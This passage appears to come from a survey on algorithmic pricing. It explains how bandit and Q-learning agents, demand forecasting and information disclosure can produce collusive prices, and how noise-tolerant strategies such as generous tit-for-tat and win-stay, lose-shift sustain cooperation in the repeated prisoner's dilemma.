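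Payoff noise breaks this pattern by giving the firms different records. They then try the low price at different times, and each finds that the low price earns more whatever the other firm charges. When one firm later experiments with the high price, the other is usually charging the low one, so the high price appears to do worse. Hansen and colleagues leave open how much noise is needed to break the pattern reliably.

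They also looked for signs of this mechanism in Amazon prices from 2014 and 2015, comparing the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 products. The correlation between the two sellers' prices tended to be close to either 0 or 1. Products with steadier demand, which the researchers inferred from how regularly new reviews appeared, had higher correlations and higher prices relative to other sellers. This fits the simulations but is weak evidence for them, because the researchers could not see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and a change in a shared wholesale price would also move both prices together.

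The simulated learning is also slow. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a period could last 15 minutes, in which case 2 million periods would take 57 years.

### Exploration that stops and exploration that doesn't

Douglas and colleagues extended this result to bandits in general. They use the same kind of prisoner's dilemma without payoff noise, so any randomness comes from the agents' own exploration. The outcome for two agents of the same type depends on how long that randomness lasts:

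| Exploration | Example | Seemingly collusive outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random forever | Epsilon-greedy with a fixed rate | Never in the long run |
| Random at first, then fading | Explore-then-commit, epsilon-greedy with a falling rate | Sometimes |
| No randomness | UCB | Always |

They explain the pattern with a measure they call synchronicity. For a given agent and action, it is the share of the times the agent took that action in which its rival took the same one. Write $\xi_H$ for an agent's synchronicity on the high price and $\xi_L$ for its synchronicity on the low price. In the example, the high price has earned the agent an average of $0.6\,\xi_H$, and the low price has earned $1 - 0.8\,\xi_L$. The high price therefore looks better when

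$$0.6\,\xi_H + 0.8\,\xi_L > 1.$$

In the eight rounds above, each firm charged each price four times, and its rival matched it on three of those four. Both synchronicities are therefore 0.75 and the sum is 1.05, just enough for the high price to look better. If the agents' choices are unrelated, the two synchronicities add up to 1 and the sum can't exceed 0.8, so the high price doesn't look better. Douglas and colleagues proved that in every prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can look better only if the two agents' choices are positively correlated.

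Permanent random exploration removes this correlation. Suppose both agents prefer the high price but choose at random in 10% of periods, so each charges the high price 95% of the time. The high price then earns an agent 0.57 on average and the low price 0.96, so one agent eventually switches. Once both prefer the low price, it earns 0.24 and the high price 0.03, so neither switches back.

The same holds for other agents that never stop exploring, provided their behaviour settles to fixed probabilities. Otherwise, the result can fail. Douglas and colleagues constructed two agents that each charge the high price with probability 0.99 in even periods and 0.51 in odd ones. Both always choose at random, but their probabilities rise and fall together, so their choices stay correlated.

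When exploration fades, a seemingly collusive outcome can arise by chance, because agents that explore at random and then commit may happen to match each other often during the trial phase. With the payoffs in the example, the chance of this falls by roughly 9% with each additional trial period, so such an outcome is very unlikely after a long trial phase.

More exploration isn't always better, however. If the exploration rate declines gradually, the agents usually spend the early rounds competing, and the average for the low price falls towards 0.2. The average for the high price stays near 0.15, because it comes mostly from scattered experiments and the rival happens to match only about a quarter of them. Competition therefore tends to survive in this example. If mutual competition paid only 0.1, both agents would come to prefer the high price and start matching each other on it. Early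 competition is poor evidence that a market is safe, because it can lead to high prices later.

Seeming collusion does not require identical software either. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB bandits different exploration settings, 41.3% of 73,000 simulated games still ended in it. When one bandit started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% did. The results changed erratically with small changes in the payoffs or settings, so even a regulator who knew both algorithms might have to run them to learn the outcome. In a separate pricing simulation with 100 prices, the UCB bandits settled at the maximum price without noise, but noise scattered their final prices.

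Douglas and colleagues point out a problem with relying on permanent exploration to keep prices low. An agent that explores forever keeps choosing actions it has learned are inferior. In a stable market without rivals, an agent whose exploration fades would earn more, so a firm that tested the two types in isolation would pick the one that can end up charging high prices.

### When estimates fall into step

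Some learners can keep prices high even if they never stop exploring at random. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that epsilon-greedy Q-learners can cooperate most of the time even though they can't see each other and never stop exploring.

In their game, two players each hold $2 and choose whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With *g* = 1.8, each ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays $0.20 more, whatever the other player does.

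Suppose both are investing. Each player occasionally experiments and finds that keeping the money pays slightly more, and eventually one of them, say Alice, switches. Bob's payoff from investing falls to 1.80, so he soon switches too. Both now earn 2, and because they keep their money in almost every round, their estimates for keeping it fall quickly. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for it hardly change and still reflect the time when both invested. Investing soon looks better to both players, they return to it at nearly the same time, and the cycle starts again.

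Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Hansen and colleagues' sellers run the same experiments at the same time, whereas these players experiment independently and only their estimation errors are correlated. They cooperate for long spells and defect for short ones, a pattern that resembles Green and Porter's price wars, although the players have no memory and so cannot punish defection. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that an observer who saw only the outcomes could not tell the two apart. Their model also shows how advertisers' bidding software could come to divide search keywords in the same way.

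More exploration weakens the coupling, but it may take a great deal. For players that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the cooperative outcome disappears once the exploration rate reaches

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At *g* = 1.8, this is two-thirds of all rounds, far above the 10% or less that researchers normally use. At *g* = 1.2, where cooperation is worth less, 18% is enough.

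This seems to contradict Douglas and colleagues, whose epsilon-greedy bandits always end up competing. The results probably differ because the two kinds of agent weight the past differently. The bandits average over all past rounds, so a short spell of mutual defection barely changes an estimate based on thousands of rounds. The Q-learners have a fixed learning rate and gradually forget old rounds, so their estimate for defection can fall sharply within a few rounds, which keeps the cycle going. Banchio and Mantegazza trace the coupling to uneven learning, where an agent revises its estimate of one action much faster than its estimate of another. If the agent revises all its estimates at the same rate, as counterfactual feedback allows, it learns to play the dominant strategy whenever there is one.

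### Sellers that estimate demand

Bandits and Q-learners treat every price as a separate option. A seller may instead estimate a demand curve from its sales records, set the price that looks best, and vary it slightly to keep learning. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers of this type under noisy demand. It compares "oblivious" sellers, which leave rivals' prices out of the estimate, with "informed" sellers, which include them.

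If all sellers are oblivious and let their price variations fade away, their average prices settle at a level that depends partly on chance. This is because *r* in the formula above depends on how the sellers' prices happened to move together while they were still changing. In Hansen and colleagues' market, two sellers whose prices vary equally could settle at any shared price from 0.27 (*r* = −1) to 0.80 (*r* = 1). Noisy demand alone therefore doesn't guarantee competitive prices for this kind of seller.

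In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, most pairs of sellers that explored equally ended above the competitive price, some of them close to the monopoly level. When one seller explored much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The seller that varies its price more gets a nearly correct estimate, because its rival's price changes are small compared with its own. The other seller's estimate can be badly wrong, because its own price changes are so small that even a slight resemblance between the two price paths can distort the estimate.

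Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller will therefore try to explore more than its rivals, until all explore at a constant rate forever. The independent variations then dominate everyone's data, *r* goes to zero, and prices converge to the competitive level. They prove this for markets where exploration is strong relative to the effect of the missing prices, and their simulations show the same convergence in markets that are far from meeting that condition.

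The step from unequal to constant exploration is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that sellers want to minimise regret, which is how much less they earn than they would with the best possible reply to their rivals' actual prices. A seller that starts to explore more will reduce its regret, but it may also cause the market price to fall from a high level to the competitive one and earn less than before. Two sellers that had settled at a high price would have no obvious reason to start exploring more, unless one of them worked out how much it could gain by undercutting.

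Constant exploration also lowers revenue. In a market where competitive revenue is 3.19 per period, two oblivious sellers earned 3.16 each when they varied their prices a little and 2.99 when they varied them more. An informed seller avoids this loss because it can separate its rival's effect on demand from its own and experiment less over time. Paired with an oblivious seller, it earned 3.19 and the oblivious one earned 3.09. Two informed sellers earned 3.19 each and charged competitive prices. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller does best to account for its rivals' prices. They interpret high prices among oblivious sellers as failures to learn, much as critics of the Q-learning experiments interpret the high prices found there.

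This comparison assumes that oblivious sellers explore forever. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied oblivious sellers that set independent random prices for a while and then stop experimenting. Suppose both sellers in Hansen and colleagues' market start with prices close to 0.30. Their variations are independent, so their first estimates are accurate, and both raise their prices to about 0.37. This joint increase is large compared with the earlier variations and soon accounts for most of the price variation in both sellers' records. Both sellers then underestimate how sensitive demand is to price and raise their prices further.

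Baek and colleagues proved that prices end above the competitive level whenever the sellers' starting prices are similar enough and all on the same side of that level. With two sellers, this condition holds for at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices. If both sellers start from the same average and initially vary their prices very little, prices that start below the competitive level rise to the monopoly price, while prices that start between the competitive and monopoly levels stay where they began. High prices also appeared, and did so quickly, in simulations based on the apartment rental market in Greater Boston, with different products and a more realistic model of demand.

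The two studies' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. Wu and Zeevi describe the result of Baek and colleagues as a case where exploration does not persist. The practical disagreement is over whether sellers that ignore their rivals would keep experimenting. Neither study has data on that, but a firm that is happy with its price has an obvious reason to stop.

Light and Wang (2026) show in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* that even when sellers experiment constantly, the bias persists and pushes prices up if their price tests are positively correlated. The tests could be correlated if, for example, competing sellers bought their software from one supplier that scheduled all their tests for the same hours.

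### Does hiding rivals' prices prevent collusion?

According to Douglas and colleagues, Brown and MacKay (2023) recommended barring pricing algorithms from responding to competitors' prices. This rule would remove one route to tacit collusion, because an algorithm could no longer directly punish a price cut. However, the bandits, Q-learners and oblivious sellers described here would already comply with the rule, and they can still reach high prices.

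The rule could even keep prices high in some markets. A seller that sees its rival's price can use it to estimate demand and discover that undercutting is profitable. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers do this and end up competing. But their sellers maximise only the next period's revenue, so they would never give up profit now to punish a rival. A more patient algorithm could use the same data to punish rivals, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did. So the result supports letting sellers use rivals' prices to estimate demand, but doesn't show that it is safe to give those prices to every algorithm.

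Even short-sighted sellers can raise prices if one knows the other's next price in advance. When Wu and Zeevi let an informed seller predict its oblivious rival's next price perfectly, including the random part, the informed seller earned 3.41 instead of 3.19, a profit gain of 31%. The oblivious seller's price rose to about 11% above the competitive level. Because the informed seller followed every movement of its rival's price, the two prices were correlated again, which made demand look less sensitive to price than it was. A rule that hid current prices but released past ones would prevent this tracking while still letting sellers estimate their rivals' effect on demand.

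Sellers might also choose not to observe rivals' prices, even if the law allowed it. Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified", since they all earn more when they all ignore one another. Wu and Zeevi respond that any single seller would gain by looking. In Light and Wang's examples with correlated experiments, seeing a rival's price can raise or lower a seller's revenue, depending on whether the bias had pushed the seller's price too high or to a level that happened to benefit it.

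The benefit of a ban on using rivals' prices therefore depends on the market. If sales are noisy and sellers use different software that keeps experimenting independently, they are likely to compete without seeing each other's prices, so a ban would remove the threat of punishment and do little harm. The case for a ban is weakest where sales are predictable and sellers use similar software that soon stops experimenting. Their prices could stay high without any punishment, and a ban would take away data that might lead sellers to lower them.

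## When agents can forecast demand

Pricing software can also collect data about buyers and use it to forecast demand. Better forecasts help sustain collusion by reducing false alarms, because firms that know demand was weak can attribute a low price to weak demand instead of starting a price war. But better forecasts also make collusion harder to sustain, because each firm can predict when cheating would be most profitable.

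In the quantity-setting market with demand averaging 300, false alarms left the firms with at most 72% of the gain from collusion. Suppose a shared forecast halves the standard deviation of the demand they can't explain, and the trigger price moves with the forecast. The firms can still catch full cheating half the time, but the false-alarm rate drops from 10% to about 0.5%, and they can keep up to 99% of the gain. A high forecast makes cheating only modestly more tempting. If the forecast rises from 300 to 325, a firm's gain from cheating rises from 1,406 to about 1,650.

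The temptation to cheat matters more where firms compete on price. A firm can take all the customers and double its profit by charging slightly less, whereas cheating in the quantity-setting market raises profit by only an eighth.

### Why the price may have to fall in a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied firms that see current demand before they act. Their argument concerns only the temptation to undercut, not false alarms. A market with two levels of demand illustrates it, using numbers from Wang and Ye (2026), *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*.

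Two firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make, and each sees the other's past prices. At a price of *p*, buyers want 10 − *p* units in a boom and 6 − *p* in a slump. They buy from the cheaper firm, or equally from both if the prices match. Booms and slumps are equally likely in every period, whatever happened before. Under competition, the price is zero and neither firm earns anything. The monopoly price is 5 in a boom, for a combined profit of 25, and 3 in a slump, for a combined profit of 9.

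If both charge the monopoly price, a firm that undercuts by a tiny amount gains 12.5 in a boom but only 4.5 in a slump. The punishment costs the same in either case. If the firms revert to the competitive price forever, the cheat loses its average collusive profit of 8.5 in every later period. This deters cheating in a boom when

$$12.5 \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,8.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{25}{42}\approx 0.595.$$

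With constant demand, a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough.

Less patient firms can still collude if they lower the boom price until cheating no longer pays. Write $\Pi_H$ for their joint profit in a boom. A cheat gains half of it now and loses an average of $(\Pi_H + 9)/4$ in each later period, so the most they can sustain is

$$\Pi_H = \frac{9\,\delta}{2-3\delta}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.55, this is about 14.1, which they earn by charging 1.71. The best collusive prices are:

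| Discount factor | Price in a slump | Price in a boom | Average joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or more | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| 0.59 | 3 | 3.62 | 16.0 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 1.71 | 11.6 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

When the discount factor is below 7/12, or about 0.583, the boom price is lower than the slump price, a pattern economists call countercyclical pricing. Rotemberg and Saloner describe this as a price war during a boom. Both firms expect the low price and charge it because a higher one would tempt them to cheat, so neither is punishing the other. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, price wars are punishments that follow weak demand the firms could not see.

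The result depends on booms being short. If demand has a 90% chance of staying at its current level each period, a firm that cheats in a boom gives up several more periods of high profit. At a discount factor of 0.55, the punishment then costs the firm 13.5 instead of 10.4. This is more than the 12.5 it would gain by cheating, so the firms can charge the full monopoly price in booms.

The effect also depends on firms being fairly impatient. Even with ten firms, a discount factor of 0.93 is enough to sustain the monopoly price in both states, compared with 0.90 under constant demand. Firms that reprice every day have discount factors very close to 1, so a boom of this size would tempt them to undercut only if there were very many of them or if they were slow to notice a price cut.

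Rotemberg and Saloner argued that their theory fits the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, partly supports the theory. Prices moved more countercyclically in industries with high margins, as the theory predicts. But the largest price falls in concentrated industries showed little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. Margins in concentrated industries with uniform products were also closer to the one-period equilibrium than to monopoly.

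### When the forecast gets better

*Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) models firms that all receive the same imperfect forecast of current demand, and examines what happens as the forecast becomes more accurate. The firms can see each other's past prices, so they don't need the forecast to detect cheating. Greater accuracy helps them match their prices to demand, but also increases the temptation to cheat when forecast demand is high.

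The boom-and-slump market shows both effects. With a discount factor of 0.55, the best collusive prices are:

| Share of forecasts that are right | Price after a low forecast | Price after a high forecast | Average joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 72.5% | 3.55 | 4.45 | 16.2 |
| 80% | 3.40 | 2.87 | 14.9 |
| 90% | 3.20 | 2.16 | 13.2 |
| 100% | 3 | 1.71 | 11.6 |

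The firms can charge the price that maximizes their joint profit for each forecast as long as forecasts are no more than 72.5% accurate, and up to that point better forecasts raise their profit slightly. Above that accuracy, a high forecast makes cheating too attractive, so they have to cut the price. Firms with a discount factor of 0.6 or more never reach this point, so better forecasts always help them, though even perfect knowledge of demand raises their joint profit only from 16 to 17.

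Miklós-Thal and Tucker concluded that better forecasting can lower prices and benefit consumers, despite policymakers' concerns. The example shows only that this is possible, because whether buyers gain or lose depends on how patient the firms are. In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), they added that the pricing algorithms firms commonly use are another reason to think fears of collusion may be overblown.

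In other markets, firms can't see each other's prices and have to infer cheating from their own sales. O'Connor and Wilson (2020), in *Reduced demand uncertainty and the sustainability of collusion*, studied such a market, in which two random shocks move demand and a new technology perfectly predicts one of them. The firms can then match prices to demand more closely and are less likely to mistake weak demand for a rival's secret price cut, but a firm that wants to cheat can use the same prediction. O'Connor and Wilson found that the technology can either enable collusion or end it, depending on the details of the market, so their model doesn't support a general presumption in either direction.

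Martin and Rasch (2022), in a working paper also called *Collusion by Algorithm*, found that the effect of better forecasting depends on whether firms can observe each other's actions. When they can't, collusive profits follow a U-shape as forecasts improve. Profits fall at first because a better forecast mainly makes cheating more tempting. They recover as forecasts approach perfection, because firms can almost always tell whether a drop in sales came from weak demand or a rival's secret price cut. With perfect forecasts, the market works as if firms could see each other's actions.

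A regulator assessing a forecasting tool would therefore need to know how well sellers can already monitor one another and forecast demand. When prices are secret, a small improvement in forecasts may lower prices if the forecasts were poor and raise them if they were already good.

### What a cartel may prefer not to know

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, each cartel member sells in its home market and holds back in the others. Information about demand in another member's market doesn't help a firm comply with this agreement, but the firm could use it to cheat by choosing when to enter that market and what price to charge.

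Suppose each of two firms has a home market like the one above, with booms and slumps that occur independently in the two markets. If firm A knows that B's market is booming, it can charge just under 5 there and earn 25. If it does not know B's demand, it does best by charging just under 3, which undercuts B in both booms and slumps and earns 15 on average. As punishment for entering B's market, A loses its home profit, which averages 17 per period. This threat deters A at discount factors of 0.595 and above if A knows that B's market is booming, and at about 0.47 and above if it does not know B's demand. Keeping demand private does not reduce the cartel's profit, because each firm still knows demand in its own market and can price accordingly.

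Stigler's view was that collusion works better the more sellers know about one another. This therefore holds for information that exposes cheating afterwards, but not always for information that arrives beforehand.

Firms that share a single market can't separate their information so neatly, but an intermediary such as a common software supplier could see demand and choose what to tell them. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, found that the intermediary would maximise the firms' collusive profit through "upper censorship". It would report demand truthfully below a cutoff but give the same report for every level above it, so the firms couldn't tell a strong boom from a mild one.

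With only two levels of demand, the intermediary reports every boom as high and also reports some slumps as high. At a discount factor of 0.55, Wang and Ye's formulas imply that it should report about 66% of slumps truthfully. After a high report, the firms know that they may be in a slump, so cheating looks less profitable and they can sustain a price of 4.49:

| What the firms know | Price in a slump | Price in a boom | Average joint profit | Average buyers' surplus |
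|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about current demand | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Current demand | 3 | 1.71 | 11.6 | 19.5 |
| The censored report | 3 or 4.49 | 4.49 | 16.5 | 9.3 |

When the intermediary reports high demand during a slump, buyers pay 4.49, well above the monopoly price of 3. Sugaya and Wolitzky also found in their general model that prices stay rigid as demand changes and exceed the monopoly level in some states.

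Censorship also weakens the case that better forecasting protects buyers. In Miklós-Thal and Tucker's model, an accurate forecast can force firms to lower their prices because every firm sees it. An intermediary can prevent these price cuts by withholding part of the forecast. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that when the intermediary discloses information optimally, a more accurate algorithm reduces consumer surplus whenever it would do so under an ordinary monopoly.

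A common supplier of pricing algorithms can also share information about individual sellers. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklós-Thal, 2026) models algorithms that respond to short-lived changes in demand for each seller's product. When the algorithms are also allowed to use changes in demand for rivals' products, prices react more strongly to both kinds of change and move together more closely. These effects are larger when one developer designs all the algorithms than when each firm designs its own, which supports antitrust authorities' current attention to common suppliers.

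### Q-learners that see current demand

The theory describes the best firms could do, but learning algorithms may never find it. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye tested Q-learners in a market like Rotemberg and Saloner's. At the start of each period, both agents observe the current level of demand, as if a third party had forecast it perfectly. They then set prices for an identical product. Their state variable includes current demand and both agents' past prices, so they can price according to demand and punish a price cut.

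Ye first reported, in May 2025, that patient agents charged the same high price in booms and slumps, although in theory they should charge more in booms. Ye traced the constant price to the state variable, which left out the previous period's demand. Agents with medium discount factors lowered their prices in booms and kept them fairly high in slumps, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. In a revision later that year, patient agents charged more in booms and impatient ones charged less, so the simulations now match the theory for both groups. For demand of 6 or 10, the theoretical switch from lower to higher prices in booms occurs at a discount factor of 7/12.

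Ye had originally left past demand out of the agents' memory partly because it does not help to detect cheating, which is true if the agreed price never changes. But if the agreed price is 5 in a boom and 3 in a slump, an agent that remembers a price of 3 needs to know whether demand was high to tell cheating from normal pricing. A constant price avoids this problem, which is probably why agents that couldn't remember past demand settled on one.

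A similar confusion arose when Ye let only one agent see demand. The other agent treated the informed agent's low prices during booms as cheating and responded with price wars in both booms and slumps. Both agents ended up charging low prices. Countercyclical pricing persisted only when both agents could see demand.

Punishment does appear to sustain the high prices. In the May 2025 version, Ye tested price cuts at every level of demand and found that the expected losses outweighed the gains, even in booms. After a price cut, prices stayed low until they reached certain combinations, which Ye calls restart points, and then jumped back to their earlier level. In Calvano and colleagues' original pricing market, prices recovered gradually.

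Ye's agents earned less when they could see demand than when they could not, and buyers did better. Wang and Ye studied this comparison in more detail, using the boom-and-slump market with 11 possible prices from 0 to 5. They ran 1,000 simulations at each discount factor from 0.50 to 0.99, for agents that knew nothing about current demand, agents that saw it exactly and agents that received a censored report. In theory, knowing demand in the linear market lowers the best collusive profit at discount factors between 0.5 and about 0.59 and raises it at higher discount factors.

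The simulations showed the reverse, with agents that saw demand earning more than uninformed ones at low discount factors and less at high ones. The same reversal appeared in a market with differentiated products and logit demand. As the theory predicts, censorship raised profits above those from full disclosure at every discount factor, provided that the intermediary reported the right share of slumps truthfully. In theory, that share should rise as firms become more patient, but in the simulations patient agents earned more when the intermediary concealed more.

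Wang and Ye treat the reversal as a general feature of Q-learning and do not identify the cause. One plausible cause at high discount factors is that agents that see demand have more to learn. They have to fill a table of 5,324 entries, against 1,331 for agents that don't see it. Perfect knowledge of demand raises profit by at most 6% in this market, so even slightly worse learning could cancel the gain. Table size can't explain why informed agents do better at low discount factors. Some of the profit there may not depend on punishment, and Wang and Ye do not test whether their agents punish price cuts.

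According to both studies, laws against sharing demand data could backfire, because algorithms that know less about demand can earn more. This conclusion applies only to markets like the simulated ones, where agents see every past price and need no help to detect cheating. When prices are secret, shared demand data could also help firms recognise a rival's price cut. The models of O'Connor and Wilson and of Martin and Rasch show that this effect, which neither simulation study includes, can make collusion more profitable.

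## Cooperation when moves are misplayed or misread

Noise can also come from the players, through execution errors (misplayed moves) and perception errors (misread ones). Researchers have studied both mainly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, usually with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Dividing these payoffs by five gives the 0-to-1 payoffs of the two-firm market with outputs of 75 and 100, so the same arithmetic applies to that market.

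### How one mistake spoils tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose two such players are cooperating, and A defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects (mistake) | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
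| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

The players take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection, and both average 2.5 instead of 3. Only another error can end the alternation. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until a further error restarts the alternation.

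These two errors are equally likely, so the alternation gives way to cooperation half the time and to mutual defection the other half. In the long run the players spend half their time alternating and a quarter in each of the other two patterns, so each averages ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, express the same result as the plain average of the four payoffs. Two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would do equally well. Rarer errors don't raise the long-run average, because they lengthen the bad spells as well as the good ones.

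A perception error does the same damage. If A misreads B's cooperation in round 2 as defection, A defects in round 3 and the alternation begins.

### Forgiving one defection in three

A repair to tit-for-tat must end the retaliation that follows an error without making defection profitable. Molander (1985) and Nowak and Sigmund (1992) studied generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the other player cooperates and cooperates with probability *q* after the other player defects.

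A partner who defects once against such a player gains 2, by earning 5 instead of 3. If the partner then cooperates again, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − *q*, which costs it 3. A single defection therefore doesn't pay as long as

$$2 \le 3\,(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A partner who defects in every round earns 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it retaliates, for an average of 1 + 4*q*. This average exceeds 3 only if *q* is above one half, so the first limit is tighter, and a player can safely forgive one defection in three.

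The calculation gives every round equal weight. If players discount future rounds by a factor δ, the limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which falls as players become less patient, from about 30% at δ = 0.95 to zero at δ = 2/3.

If 1% of moves are misplayed, two players who each forgive a third of defections average about 2.97 points per round. If 10% are misplayed, they average about 2.74, and even two players who always tried to cooperate would average only 2.89. Generosity works for both misplayed and misread moves, since a player can stop retaliating without knowing who started the retaliation.

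### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

In contrite tit-for-tat, each move depends on both players' standing. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round or defected in response to an unjustified defection. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. A contrite player defects if it is in good standing and the other player is not, and otherwise cooperates. After defecting by mistake, it therefore accepts one round of punishment without retaliating.

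Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones.

The table follows Boerlijst and colleagues' analysis of both strategies. In each column, two players use the same strategy and A makes a single error in round 2, either by misplaying its own move or by misreading B's cooperation as defection (C is cooperation, D is defection, and A's move comes first):

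| Round | Contrite, A misplays | Contrite, A misreads | Win-stay, lose-shift, A misplays | Win-stay, lose-shift, A misreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C / C | C / C | C / C | C / C |
| 2 | D / C | C / C | D / C | C / C |
| 3 | C / D | D / C | D / D | D / C |
| 4 | C / C | C / D | C / C | D / D |
| 5 | C / C | D / C | C / C | C / C |
| 6 | C / C | C / D | C / C | C / C |

Contrition repairs the execution error in two rounds but fails after the perception error. A defects in round 3 because it believes B was in the wrong. B, who did nothing wrong, punishes A in round 4. A sees this as another unjustified defection and punishes B in turn, and each continues to believe it is only responding to the other. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this because both players see that their moves differed, defect together once and then cooperate again.

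Players lose many points in that round of joint defection. After an execution error, a contrite pair loses 2 points in total, a generous pair loses about 3 on average, and a win-stay, lose-shift pair loses 5. After a perception error, the generous pair loses about 2 points and the win-stay, lose-shift pair loses 5, while the contrite pair loses a point in every round for as long as the feud lasts.

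*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the three repairs using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. Generosity did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrition was even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. This ranking covers only execution errors, and Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist once players also make perception errors.

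Nowak and Sigmund had been more positive about win-stay, lose-shift in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), which reports its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations. The size of the temptation payoff explains part of the disagreement. A player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns 5, then 1 when both players defect, for a total of 6, the same as two rounds of cooperation. If there is any chance that the second round won't take place, defection earns slightly more. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the strategy can resist invasion if the temptation payoff is somewhat lower, such as 3.5, but not if it is 5.

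Boerlijst and colleagues also ran evolutionary simulations that began with unconditional defectors and included rare execution errors. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. With a payoff of 3.5, 71 runs did. Another 20 ended with win-stay, lose-shift or its variants, and the other 9 got stuck alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They also describe Prudent Pavlov, a more cautious variant of win-stay, lose-shift that resists invasion and corrects both kinds of error.

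*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* examines strategies that respond to the other player's last several moves and identifies those that sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Almost all of them remain approximate equilibria if execution errors are extremely rare. Tit-for-tat is an exception, because a player facing it would earn about 3 by always cooperating, compared with 2.25 by playing tit-for-tat too.

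### Learners that find a repair by themselves

Learning agents don't start with any of these strategies. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied when two such agents learn to cooperate. The agents use an algorithm closely related to Q-learning and observe both players' last moves without error. Their exploration is epsilon-greedy, which means they move at random in a share ε of rounds, and these random moves act like execution errors.

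When exploration is rare and both players use the same strategy, only three strategies can be stable for such learners, and tit-for-tat is not one of them. The three are always defect, win-stay lose-shift, and a "grim trigger" that cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation.

Exploration greatly affects how much cooperation a strategy produces. Suppose ε is 0.1, so that each player makes the opposite of its intended move in 5% of rounds. Two win-stay, lose-shift players then both cooperate in about 82% of rounds. Two grim-trigger players do so in only 2.5%, because they stop cooperating after any error and resume only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round.

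Barfuss and Meylahn derived the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone, the discount factor has to satisfy

$$\delta > \frac{2(T-1)+\epsilon\,(1-S-T)}{2(1-\epsilon)^2}.$$

In one of the two games, *T* is 1.5 and *S* is −0.2. The required discount factor is 0.50 when exploration is negligible, 0.60 when ε is 0.1 and 0.93 when ε is 0.3. When ε is above about a third, no discount factor is high enough.

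They then removed the randomness from learning by letting each agent update its estimates with exact averages instead of its own experience. From random starting estimates, these agents reached win-stay, lose-shift in at most 40–50% of cases, and only if the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. Next, they had each agent learn from a limited sample, keeping its strategy fixed for 2,048 or 4,096 rounds and then updating from its experience in those rounds. The share of runs that reached win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80%, and was close to 100% for many other settings.

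The researchers suspect that random fluctuations knock learners out of the less stable strategies more often than out of win-stay, lose-shift. In their simulations, the shares of runs in the other two strategies rose at first and then fell, while the share in win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Xu and Zhao used similar reasoning to show that persistent exploration leads learners without memory to compete. In both cases, noise favours the outcome that is hardest to leave, and which outcome that is depends on whether the agents can respond to past moves.

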